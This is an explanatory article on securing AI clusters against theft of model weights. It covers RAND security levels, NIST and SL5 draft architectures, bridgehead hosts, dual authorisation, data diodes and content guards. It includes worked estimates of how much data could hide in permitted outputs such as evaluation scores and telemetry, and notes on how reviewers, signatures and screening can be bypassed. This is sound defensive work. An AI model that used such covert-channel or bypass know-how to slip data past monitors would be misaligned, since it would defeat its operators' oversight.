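# Gateway designs for moving data and model weights out of secured AI clusters

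## What has to cross the boundary of a secured AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of computers, with specialised chips and very fast links between them, on which a company trains AI models or runs them for users. The operator of a secured cluster wants above all to keep the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, inside it. Other data has to enter and leave every day through a gateway, a controlled transfer point between the cluster and the outside. Data entering the cluster is called ingress, data leaving it is called egress, and unauthorised egress is called exfiltration. The right gateway design depends on what has to pass through it, how much of it there is and how much delay is acceptable.

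### Model weights, and why one stolen copy is enough

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it uses in them. Their size on disk is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit numbers as the usual formats. A model with a trillion weights would therefore take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits or 1 terabyte at 8. That agrees with the research organisation RAND (2024), which put the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow.

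The weights file holds the results of all the expensive work of making a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and research. A thief who copies the file avoids all these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together) and computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes, about four for every three words).

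The owner cannot take back a stolen copy. The thief runs it on his own machines, where the owner can neither monitor it nor switch it off. Thiergart (2025) adds in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

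Some secrets are much smaller than the weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and Thiergart points out that a valuable training trick may be a couple of lines of code. A gateway that limits the volume of outgoing data suits weights because they are large, but it does little to protect secrets this small.

### Which attacker the cluster has to withstand

RAND defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. It then drew up a benchmark of protective measures for each level with help from experts it interviewed. The right-hand column below lists measures relevant to the boundary.

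| Level | Attacker | Measures at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Sensitive data stays internal |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | No transport of weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
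| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on output rate; specialised hardware for all external interfaces |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

The important step for gateways is from SL3 to SL4. Up to SL3, an operator may rely on well-written software at the boundary. From SL4 on, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware with the critical security guarantees and wants them built into dedicated hardware. The experts agreed much less about these upper levels than about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

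In May 2025 Thiergart informally guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for SL3, which an organisation should be able to put in place within six to twelve months. There is no comparably complete list for SL5.

### Why nobody can seal the cluster completely

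Customers must be able to query a model for it to be of use to them, so a laboratory that serves customers cannot defend its cluster by cutting every connection. RAND assumed that commercial models must stay available online, usually through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which other programs send requests. Its SL5 benchmark therefore places weights on a fully isolated network "except for production use". In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, and a year later Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a laboratory could go on answering queries at all at that level.

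RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, but only for a narrow class of users. It proposes facilities for inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) that combine strict partitioning with data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. RAND says operators could build such facilities today with proven technology. Because they require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and concedes that these constraints limit their general use.

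A laboratory with no customers would still need a gateway. Its researchers have to get results out, and training data and new code have to get in. The main flows look roughly like this:

| Flow | Direction | Typical size | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to users | Out | About 4.5 kilobytes for 750 words | Seconds |
| Logs and telemetry | Out | At least as much as the prompts and answers they record, plus machine readings | Minutes for alerts, days for audits |
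| Research results | Out | Kilobytes for summaries, gigabytes for raw output | Hours to days |
| Training checkpoints | Out | Terabytes, often several times the finished weights | Hours to days |
| Finished weights | Out | 1 to 2 terabytes per trillion weights | Days; rare |
| Prompts | In | Kilobytes, or megabytes with long documents | Seconds |
| Training data | In | Ten terabytes or more | Days to weeks, unless it arrives as a live stream |
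| Code and updates | In | Megabytes to gigabytes | Days; hours for an urgent security fix |

The training-data figure comes from a rumour about GPT-4 that RAND repeats, and collections of video would be far larger. The answer size assumes six bytes per English word, and most of the other entries are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Checkpoints are snapshots that let a training run resume after a failure. They are larger than the finished weights because they also hold the training algorithm's working values. Logs can stay inside the boundary if the security team works there, but an outside auditor will want some of them.

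In the table, single items that have to leave within seconds are tiny, and the items measured in terabytes can wait for hours or days. An operator can therefore use separate routes, a narrow one for daily traffic and a slow, heavily supervised one for moving whole models. The first row is the difficult case because, although each answer is small, a popular service sends a great many of them.

Incoming data can carry an attack on the systems that hold the weights, in the form of poisoned training examples, malicious code, or prompts that manipulate the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires all external data to wait in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until automated screening clears it. People review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection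 is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An operator should therefore assume that some hostile input will get through, and that the outgoing side of the gateway will one day handle traffic from an internal machine the attacker controls.

### NIST's four zones

Network engineers call traffic between a cluster and the outside "north-south" and traffic among the machines inside it "east-west". East-west traffic in an AI cluster is enormous. Guo and Tomlinson explain that during training, thousands of chips must repeatedly exchange and combine their corrections to the weights, which fills the internal network with sudden bursts of traffic. Inspecting that traffic in transit would slow training badly. A gateway handles only north-south traffic, which is one reason the boundary is an attractive place for strict controls.

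Training a model across several sites blurs the distinction between internal and external traffic. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft joins distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together. Traffic that used to stay inside a building then travels between sites, and attackers can try to intercept it on the way.

For a single data centre, Guo and Tomlinson adapt a plan that NIST first drew up for scientific supercomputers. It has four zones:

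- The computing zone holds the machines that train and run models.
- The data storage zone holds training data, models and other files.
- The access zone connects the data centre to outside networks and checks the identity of users and administrators.
- The management zone holds the tools for configuring, monitoring and auditing everything else.

The access zone does much more in an AI data centre than in a supercomputer, where it mainly lets scientists log in and move files. In an AI data centre, it also contains what NIST calls an AI gateway, which receives requests for the model, routes them to suitable servers, counts tokens, limits request rates and filters content. The zone also includes a data transfer node, a machine for moving large files quickly between internal and external storage. According to the source, some high-security sites can limit the rate of their ingress and egress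 gateways, but it gives no figures.

NIST's "AI gateway" is narrower than a gateway in the sense used here. It handles only prompts and answers, while bulk files pass through the data transfer node and administrators log in by a separate route. Guo and Tomlinson also allow the AI gateway to sit in the computing zone for some applications. A defender who adopts the four-zone plan must treat all these routes as parts of one boundary, because the weights can still be stolen through a lax transfer node even if the AI gateway is strict.

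The document is an initial public draft of NIST Special Publication 800-239, dated July 2026. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and supply chains to other work. NIST took comments from July 27 to September 25, 2026, so the July text does not reflect them. Private companies don't have to follow it, though Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says that earlier NIST publications ended up in federal procurement rules and that this one may too.

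### The nested layout of the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues ask defenders to plan for a far stronger attacker, the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a state's infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main example of a site worth such an effort is a laboratory close to fully automated AI research. Because that laboratory earns more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, a much more closed design is plausible.

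The layout has three nested regions. The outermost is the outside world. The next is the SL5 Network, where the laboratory develops, trains and uses its models internally. This network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any external network. It may span several buildings and cities, including remote offices, as long as every site meets the full physical requirements and traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

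The innermost areas, the Weight Enclaves, are the only places where systems have direct access to the protected weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's inner workings happen there. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility and may run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Experiments that AI models design and carry out run in confined environments in the wider SL5 Network, where the rules on code are looser. Enclaves may not have direct network connections to one another, and transfers above the outgoing bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

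The design therefore has two boundaries with different rules. No network link connects the outside world to the SL5 Network, so a member of the public cannot query a model there. A live but narrow connection between the SL5 Network and a Weight Enclave lets signed code in and answers out. The enclaves are also called "air-gapped subnetworks", which is confusing because the design provides for API access. In practice, the inner boundary is the one that needs a gateway running continuously.

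This text is also a first draft, version 0.1 of March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit industry group behind it, limited it to measures that take years to prepare and expects to refine it considerably. A copy of the group's information page, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), still shows version 0.1 but adds an update dated June 4, 2026. The update may mean small corrections to the March text, but it does not indicate a second version.

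### Two demands on any gateway

A gateway has to be the only path across the cluster's boundary. RAND's list of attack routes includes extra copies of sensitive data and alternative ways of logging in that are less secure, and RAND stresses that strong protection on one route does not make up for a gap on another. Thiergart mentioned in her 2025 talk that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own laptops, where no device at the edge of a data centre can protect them. US agencies now give similar advice for training and testing highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, their guidance of October 16, 2026 tells operators to restrict an agent's network access to a strict list of approved destinations and to route any access it needs through a monitored gateway.

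The gateway must also let out less data than an attacker needs to steal the model. Thiergart and colleagues base their bandwidth limit on the assumption that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where it is not. Whether the assumption holds depends on who uses the model. Suppose an attacker could replace every permitted answer with a piece of a 2-terabyte model. If a laboratory's staff and programs request a million 750-word answers a day, 4.5 gigabytes leave the cluster daily, and the theft would take about 440 days. It would take less than five days at a public service that sends a hundred million such answers a day.

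## Bridgehead hosts and the steps of a controlled transfer

When a gateway is the only path across a cluster's boundary, the simplest designs send all traffic through a bridgehead host, a hardened computer that ends each connection from one side and opens a separate one to the other. Data crosses only when a program on the host reads it in and writes it out again, so the operator can put checks, approvals and delays between the read and the write.

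### How a bridgehead differs from a router, a firewall and a proxy

Networks carry data in packets, small blocks that each begin with a header of addresses and control information. A router reads the destination address and forwards the packet. A firewall compares the packet with a list of rules, such as which machines may use which services, and then forwards or drops it. With either device, a forwarded packet arrives largely as the sender built it, and the machines at the two ends communicate directly.

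A bridgehead host reassembles incoming packets into a file or message and discards the packets. If the contents are allowed through, the host's own network software builds new packets with new headers. This keeps malformed headers from outside, and information hidden in the headers of outgoing packets, from getting past the host. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists this technique, "network protocol termination", among common technologies for linking networks of different sensitivity. It doesn't remove anything hidden in the contents, because the host copies them unchanged.

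A bridgehead host often runs a proxy, which also ends one connection and starts another. But a proxy is a program that may share its machine with other services, other routes may lead around it, and it often relays encrypted web traffic that it cannot read. A bridgehead is a whole machine with no route around it, and it can hold a file for hours while people and programs examine it. The Australian Signals Directorate insists that nobody should be able to bypass the components that enforce security.

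Unlike a hardware one-way link, an ordinary server with two network ports depends on a software setting to keep its two networks separate. If an administrator mistakenly turns on the operating system's packet forwarding between the ports, the bridgehead becomes a router.

The word "bridgehead" doesn't seem to have a settled meaning for AI clusters, and its best-established use in computing has little to do with security. Microsoft's *How Active Directory Replication Topology Works*, a guide to the software many companies use to manage accounts and computers, uses "bridgehead server" for a server that copies directory changes between sites. Connections enter and leave a site through this server, but the name doesn't imply that anyone inspects the data. Closer security terms are "bastion host" (a hardened machine exposed to an outside network) and "jump host" (a machine administrators log in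 to before they can reach others). A buyer who sees "bridgehead" in a product description should ask whether the product ends connections.

*Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes cross-domain security as a way of managing risk along the whole flow of data, "not just a single appliance". It assumes attackers who can develop or buy exploits for unknown software flaws and chain several together. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that NCSC now treats a transfer as a pipeline of functions, each adding some confidence in the data. If one machine performs every function, an attacker who takes it over can bypass them all.

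### Sending out one evaluation result

Suppose a researcher inside the cluster has tested a model on 1,000 programming tasks and wants to send the scores to a colleague outside. The file has one row per task, with a task number and a score between 0.00 and 1.00, and is about 10 kilobytes. Most of the procedure below comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026), a set of rules for government systems, and the second approver comes from the SL5 draft.

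The researcher files a request that gives the file's name, the recipient, the reason and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The request prevents casual, anonymous copying, because the Australian rules hold users accountable for every transfer. It does little to stop someone who has stolen the researcher's account and can write a plausible reason.

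Two people then open the file and decide whether it may leave. For secret and top-secret systems, the Australian rules require review by one "trustworthy source" verified by the chief information security officer. A second reviewer makes it harder for one bribed or careless person to let something out. If each reviewer catches 80 per cent of improper requests and they judge independently, together they catch 96 per cent, but they still catch only 80 per cent if the second merely trusts the first. An attacker who controls the machine that displays the file can also show the reviewers a harmless version.

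After approval, the system copies the file to a staging area where the researcher cannot change it, and compares its hash with the one in the request. Without this step, someone could get a harmless file approved and then replace it. The protection fails if the researcher's account can still write to the staging area, or if the system copies more than the approved file.

Automatic checks of format and content come next. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, says exports of highly formatted text need a search for protective markings (labels such as "secret"), a purpose-built filter, and checks on the type and range of each value. For the evaluation result, the filter would accept only 1,000 task numbers in order and scores with exactly two decimal places. These rules limit hidden data as well as mistakes. A two-decimal score has 101 possible values and can carry at most 6.7 bits,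 so an attacker who freely chose all 1,000 scores could hide about 830 bytes. With fifteen decimal places, the same file could hide about 6,200 bytes. Moving a 2-terabyte model out at 830 bytes per file would take 2.4 billion files.

A comments column would undo much of this. GCSB warns that loosely formatted text can contain hidden data, and that pieces of text can be more sensitive together than separately. The Australian rules add a keyword search of all text leaving secret systems, which catches a pasted project name but not a paraphrase. A file that fails any check goes into quarantine until someone reviews it.

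Once the file has passed, an authorised person or service signs it digitally. The signing program combines the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. In the Australian procedure, the reviewer signs before the keyword search, and the export point then validates the signature. The advantage of signing last is that the signature also covers the result of the automatic checks. In either order, a signature proves only who approved which bytes. An attacker who steals the key, or can send files to a service that signs whatever it receives, can get any file through the signature check.

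The bridgehead host validates the file's signature and confirms that the recipient is on a list of permitted destinations. If both checks pass, it opens a new connection and sends the file; otherwise, it blocks the transfer. If the validation software crashes, the host should fail closed, meaning that it sends nothing until someone repairs the software. The main weakness of this step is that an attacker who controls the host can skip the validation. Once the host has sent a file, the operator can't recall it, even if the approval was a mistake.

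Finally, the system records the transfer. The Australian rules recommend noting who authorised it, what moved, from where to where, when, why and how. The operator must check at least part of this log every month, and all of it for secret and top-secret systems. An investigator can use the log to find an employee who has been exporting unusually many files, though it doesn't prevent the transfers when they happen. It should be kept on a separate machine, where the bridgehead can add entries but can't alter old ones. Monthly checks suit a handful of files a day but would be far too slow for a public service's answers, through which someone could extract the whole model in less than five days.

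People can't approve a million answers a day one by one, so they have to approve a rule in advance and have a program apply it. The Australian rules allow this by accepting verified services, as well as people, as trustworthy sources. The two-person procedure is for files that leave occasionally and don't fit a rule.

### Dual authorisation

The SL5 draft includes dual authorisation (control AC-3(2) in NIST's general catalogue of security controls), which means two authorised people must approve an action before the system carries it out. Thiergart and colleagues let the operator decide which actions need this, but emphasise those that touch the protected models or the keys that guard them. Releasing an evaluation result would not automatically need two approvals. For operations on weights, at least one of the two approvers must hold the draft's highest level of personnel clearance. Thiergart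 and colleagues want a second approver partly because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can, so a spy might pass the checks.

The draft allows two ways of enforcing the rule. In an approval workflow, software waits until it has recorded two approvals and then acts. This is simple to build, but an administrator who controls the software may be able to forge the second approval. Split knowledge relies on cryptography instead. To divide a key *k* between two people, the system generates a random number *a* of the same length, gives *a* to one person, and gives *b* = *k* XOR *a* to the other. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and outputs 1 wherever they differ. Either share alone reveals nothing about *k*, but *a* XOR *b* restores it. No administrator can forge the missing share. The whole key exists briefly on the machine that combines the shares, so that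 machine needs protection too.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a working system of this type in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company says an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. Permission expires automatically after a limited period. Without this expiry, people would accumulate access they no longer need, leaving more accounts worth stealing and more for the security team to monitor.

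Anthropic uses this system to control who may reach the weights, whereas the export procedure above controls what may leave. An operator needs both, since someone authorised to access the weights may not be authorised to send them elsewhere. Anthropic's security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who already have access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. This group includes the employees who use the two-party system, so Anthropic's claim for the control is modest, mainly that the compromise of one user's account is less likely to expose the weights.

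Two-person control fails when the two people collude, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make this harder. Two-person control also slows everything down, and NIST warns operators to consider emergencies when safety requires an immediate response. For a gateway, it makes sense to let any one person on duty shut it but require two to reopen it.

### Bringing in an outside dataset

Incoming data needs different checks because it might do harm once inside. Suppose the laboratory buys a collection of 10 million documents for training. Under control AC-4, the collection first goes to the separate staging area that the SL5 draft requires. The transfer mechanism must enforce the screening so that engineers can't bypass it. Isolating the documents protects against anything that needs a live connection to internal machines, but the laboratory must still decide whether to let them in.

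The decision starts with automated screening under control AC-4(15), which must look for three kinds of hostile content: poisoning attempts (training examples meant to give the model a hidden fault), jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions), and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misjudge them). The control covers everything a model might take as input, including configuration files and audio. Operators set the thresholds according to risk, with stricter ones for training data and infrastructure code.

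Flagged data, ambiguous cases and files the screening couldn't process go into quarantine. Control AC-4(9) then requires people to review quarantined data before anyone clears or rejects it. They may review all of it or a sample large enough to test whether the screening works. The draft doesn't explain what happens to quarantined documents outside the sample, though the cautious reading is that they stay in quarantine. It is also unclear whether data that passes the automated screening still needs human review. In the draft's overview, data waits until it has completed both steps, but AC-4 itself lets data through once it passes the automated screening.

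Sampling is hard to avoid at this scale. If the screening wrongly flags one document in a thousand, the collection produces 10,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would take five full-time reviewers about a month. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, the work would take about four person-years. An operator can loosen the thresholds to reduce the load, but then more hostile documents pass.

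People who review quarantined documents never see the ones that the screening wrongly passed. Suppose an attacker planted 100 documents and the screening caught 90. If people also read 1,000 randomly chosen documents from those that passed, the chance of finding even one of the remaining ten would be about 0.1 per cent. Random checks can reveal a widespread problem in a dataset, but they are nearly useless for finding a few carefully placed items.

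A detection rate of 90 per cent may be optimistic against a capable attacker. Thiergart and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved. They require operators to invest in research and say it is uncertain whether sufficient breakthroughs will come. Some hostile inputs also target the screening, such as text designed to mislead a language model that reviews code. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about coordinated attacks on software and training data, in which each attack could make the other more damaging.

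NCSC's earlier pattern for importing data offers a partial alternative to detecting malicious content. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a vendor's brochure, explains that the operator converts complex files into a simple format and then verifies their structure and meaning. Converting a PDF to plain text removes any program hidden in the PDF, whether or not anyone has seen that program before. The brochure notes that antivirus programs and sandboxes (closed environments in which suspicious files can run harmlessly) depend on recognising malicious content and so protect poorly against new attacks. Digital Watch reports that NCSC is gradually replacing its original import and export patterns with new ones, though its older principles remain part of its product assurance scheme for now.

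Conversion is worth doing for an AI cluster, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of misleading training examples and manipulative instructions, which work just as well in plain text because the harm comes from their meaning. The laboratory can reduce the damage by using outside data only where necessary, recording which model used which dataset, and keeping models that read unscreened text away from tools that can send data out.

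### Hardening the host

Every file in both procedures passes through a bridgehead host, and some of those files will be malicious. Hardening the host means reducing what an attacker can use on it and what they gain by taking it over.

The host should run only a minimal operating system, the transfer program, the checks assigned to it and a logging program. It doesn't need a web browser, a compiler or a general-purpose remote desktop. The operator can also allow only listed programs to run. NIST calls this a deny-all, permit-by-exception policy, and the SL5 draft adopts it as control CM-7(5) for Weight Enclaves, where it also bans interactive coding. The draft doesn't explicitly extend these rules to a boundary host, but a host that guards an enclave should meet at least the same standard as the machines inside.

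An allowlist tool compares a program's signature or hash with the approved list before the program starts. This blocks newly arrived malicious programs, but not attacks that exploit a flaw in an approved program. The transfer program is the most likely target because it reads files from untrusted sources. Anthropic, which uses allowlists on employees' devices, claims only that, together with its monitoring software, they block "less sophisticated malware". Because allowlists don't protect against flaws in approved programs, operators should also control changes to those programs. Anthropic requires changes to the code repositories that hold its security infrastructure to be cryptographically signed and, in some cases, to undergo extra reviews.

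Administrators need powerful access to the host, and an attacker who gains that access can switch off every check. NCSC's *Security Architecture Anti-patterns* describes two relevant design mistakes. The first is "browse-up" administration, which means managing a more trusted system from a less trusted device. If an administrator configures the bridgehead from the laptop they use for email, a malicious attachment may be enough to take over the gateway. Administrators should use a dedicated machine that is at least as well protected as the host. The second mistake is "management bypass", where the administration network offers a way around the defences on the main network.

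The second mistake is easy to make with a modern server because it contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor through which administrators can restart the machine and change its firmware remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that these controllers work independently of the operating system and connect to the management zone over their own network. An allowlist on the host therefore can't restrict them. A separate management zone, as in NIST's supercomputer guide (Special Publication 800-223), is not enough for a bridgehead, because if controllers on both sides of the boundary share a management network, that network is a second crossing. The operator then has to split the network or guard it as strictly as the first crossing.

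The host should also hold as little as possible worth stealing. It should never store model weights, even temporarily, because whole models should leave by a separate, more heavily supervised route. It should delete each file from staging after release. It needs only the public key to validate signatures, so the private signing key can stay in dedicated hardware elsewhere. The keys that encrypt its connections should be short-lived, so that stolen copies soon stop working. An attacker who takes over the host can still misuse its open connections, but can't sign new exports later from somewhere else.

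Incoming and outgoing traffic should have separate hosts. The inbound host reads files written by outsiders and is the machine most exposed to attack from outside. If it also handles exports, one successful malicious file gives the attacker control of the exit. With two hosts, the attacker still has to move through the internal network to reach the outbound host, which gives the security team a chance to detect the intrusion. This design requires at least one extra machine, and both hosts need prompt security updates, which must arrive through the inbound staging area.

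## One-way links and content guards

A bridgehead host keeps two networks apart only as long as its software works. A data diode uses hardware to let traffic flow only one way, so an attacker who takes over the computers at both ends still can't send anything backwards through it. But a diode lets everything through in the permitted direction, so high-security gateways combine it with a guard, a device that releases only data meeting fixed rules of format and content.

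### How a data diode works

A fibre-optic link usually has two strands of glass. Each end has a light source that sends on one strand and a detector that receives on the other. An optical data diode has a single strand, with only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. A software update or stolen password cannot reverse it, because someone would have to enter the building and install different parts.

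Standard network cards often stop sending when they receive no light, because that normally means a broken cable. Designers prevent this by supplying light to the sending card from another source on its own side.

Some systems described as one-way lack this hardware. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026), a preprint about AI terminals that only receive data, compares three arrangements: broadcast receivers with no transmitting circuitry, certified hardware diodes, and ordinary internet connections with outgoing traffic disabled. The first two stay one-way even if the software is faulty. The third depends on correct configuration, so a defender should treat it as a firewall rule.

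### Sending data without acknowledgements

Most file transfers use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiver continually confirms what has arrived. Before any data moves, the sender sends a request to open a connection, the receiver replies, and the sender confirms the reply. A diode blocks the receiver's reply, so the sender repeats its request a few times and then stops. Even a connection that was already open would stall, because TCP limits how much data can be sent without confirmation.

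The operator therefore puts a proxy on each side of the diode. The sending proxy makes a normal TCP connection with the source, confirms receipt and stores the file. It then splits the file into numbered packets and sends them using a simpler protocol that needs no reply. The receiving proxy reassembles the file, checks its hash and delivers it over a second TCP connection. The programs at either end work as usual, but the confirmation sent to the source means only that the file reached the sending proxy.

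The sending proxy can't find out which packets were lost, so it has to send spare data in advance. In the simplest method, the proxy follows every 100 packets with one more that is the XOR of all 100. If one of these 101 packets is lost, the receiver recovers it by XORing the 100 that arrived. Stronger codes, such as Reed-Solomon, add several repair packets. With *k* data packets and *m* repair packets, the receiver can rebuild the data from any *k* of the *k* + *m*.

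A few repair packets make file transfers much more reliable. A 1-gigabyte file in packets of 1,000 bytes takes a million packets. If the link loses one packet in a million at random, the whole file arrives with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. If the proxy adds two repair packets to every 100, a group fails only when at least three of its 102 packets are lost, which has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. The file has 10,000 groups, so about one transfer in 600 million fails, with 2 per cent more traffic.

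Packet losses often come in bursts, for example when the receiver's memory fills up, and a burst can destroy a whole group of packets. The sending proxy can spread each group's packets over time and keep its speed below what the receiver can handle. If a file still arrives incomplete, the receiving proxy can raise an alarm on its own side, but someone has to request the file again by another route.

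### What each direction protects

An inward diode carries data only into the cluster. An attacker who controls a machine inside can't send weights out through it, even slowly, and can't hide data in replies or error messages, because there are none. The attacker would need another route to steal the weights.

Incoming data can still do harm. Srinivasan and Vasu list several risks, including flaws in the software that unpacks the data, files that expand until they exhaust the machine's memory, and poisoned model updates. They propose verifying a digital signature before the receiver processes anything else. This makes sense for updates from a few trusted organisations. It helps much less with prompts, because a signature can identify a customer but can't show that the customer's text is harmless.

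An outward diode carries results out and blocks commands from outside. It suits a power station whose owner wants engineers elsewhere to see turbine readings but fears that someone will tamper with the turbines. In *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, an article from a supplier of industrial security equipment, Ginter notes that recent guidance from the NCSC and partner agencies includes one-way hardware for industrial sites.

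An outward diode alone does not protect model weights from theft. At 10 gigabits per second, a 2-terabyte model would pass through it in 27 minutes. The thief couldn't send commands in through the diode, but malicious code delivered earlier in an update could follow instructions written in advance.

### Two diodes for a service that answers prompts

An inference service must take in prompts and send out answers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends physically separate paths for the two directions, with one-way hardware on each. A brochure from the supplier Everfox, *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), proposes the same arrangement.

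With two such paths, a server outside the cluster gives each prompt a number and sends it through the inward diode. The model's answer comes back through the outward diode with the same number, which the server uses to match it to the waiting user. The inward diode can't return an acknowledgement, so the server treats the answer as confirmation that the prompt arrived and resends the prompt if no answer comes within, say, thirty seconds.

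Two diodes pointing in opposite directions form a loop, so an attacker can still communicate both ways with a machine inside. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a threat in which someone sends malicious software in by one path to leak data by the other. A pair of diodes therefore can't rule out theft the way a single inward diode does for its own link.

The pair of diodes still has advantages over one two-way cable. On a two-way cable, every incoming connection produces outgoing acknowledgements and error messages, whose headers and timing can carry hidden data. With separate paths, all outgoing data has to leave through the outbound diode, where the operator can concentrate the checks. The inner ends of the two diodes must connect to separate machines, for the same reason that a gateway needs separate inbound and outbound hosts.

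A guard can go between two diodes that point the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this kind of intermediate zone a "diode sandwich". On the outgoing path, the first diode leads from the cluster to the guard and the second from the guard to the outside. An outsider can't send anything to the guard over this path. A compromised machine inside can send it data but gets no response that could reveal how the guard works. A service with a sandwich in each direction needs four diodes and two guards.

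### How a guard checks and releases data

Guards come from government and military networks, where staff need to move data between systems with different classifications. The equipment that connects such systems is usually called a cross-domain solution. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* defines this as a controlled interface for accessing or transferring information between security domains. A transfer guard typically works in four steps.

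The guard starts with a protocol break, ending the incoming connection as a bridgehead host does. It then converts the data to a simple format. In one method Everfox explains for PDF files, software extracts a description of the file, discards the original and builds a new PDF from the description. Everfox says this removes even attacks that exploit unknown flaws. That claim is too strong if one machine does everything, because the software that reads the original PDF may have an unknown flaw that lets an attacker choose what the converter produces.

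A separate component should therefore check the result. Tutin, writing for the security company Glasswall, describes a system that converts files in software and verifies them on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. The converter can be complicated and even untrustworthy, as long as the checker is simple and the attacker can't alter it. The checker compares the data with a fixed schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type, length and range of each.

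If every field passes, the guard writes a fresh copy and releases it. Otherwise it blocks or quarantines the data. The Australian Signals Directorate wants these devices to block everything by default and to fail closed.

An NSA office oversees cross-domain equipment for US government networks. CSIAC (2024), a US defence information centre, says in slides that the office runs a uniform testing programme and has issued design requirements called "Raise the Bar" (version 4.1 is dated July 2022). The programme is for national security systems, so private AI laboratories don't have to use it, but it gives them a source of tested products.

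Britain's NCSC earlier published 13 principles, each describing protection against one type of attack. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, assessors should measure a product against all 13 for its specific use. Tutin singles out protection against attacks through network protocols and through content as critical. A diode with proxies helps against protocol attacks, but protecting against content attacks requires a guard. NCSC's 2026 guidance also covers calls to services in other environments through APIs, as Digital Watch reports, which is how an inference service works.

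An approved guard still has to be assessed and configured for its particular use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a risk assessment for one use doesn't automatically apply to another, and that the operator has to know the structure of the data before writing the rules. A guard that works well on military position reports may have no useful rules for a chatbot's answers.

### Data that a guard can check

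Guards work best on short records with few possible values. Suppose each of a cluster's 10,000 servers sends out one status record a minute. Each record contains a temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 120, a power reading in steps of 10 watts up to 10,000 watts, and one of 16 status codes. The guard adds the server number and time itself.

The guard can check every field, but it can't verify that the temperature is true. An attacker who controls all the servers could use the three values as a code. The values have 121 × 1,001 × 16 possible combinations, so each record could carry about 21 bits. The cluster sends 14.4 million records a day, so the attacker could hide about 38 megabytes a day. Moving a 2-terabyte model out this way would take about 145 years.

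If an engineer adds a 200-byte field for free-text notes, the same stream can carry another 2.9 gigabytes a day, more than all the other fields combined, and the theft takes less than two years. An operator who wants the notes could keep them inside the cluster and send out a number that refers to a message on a fixed list.

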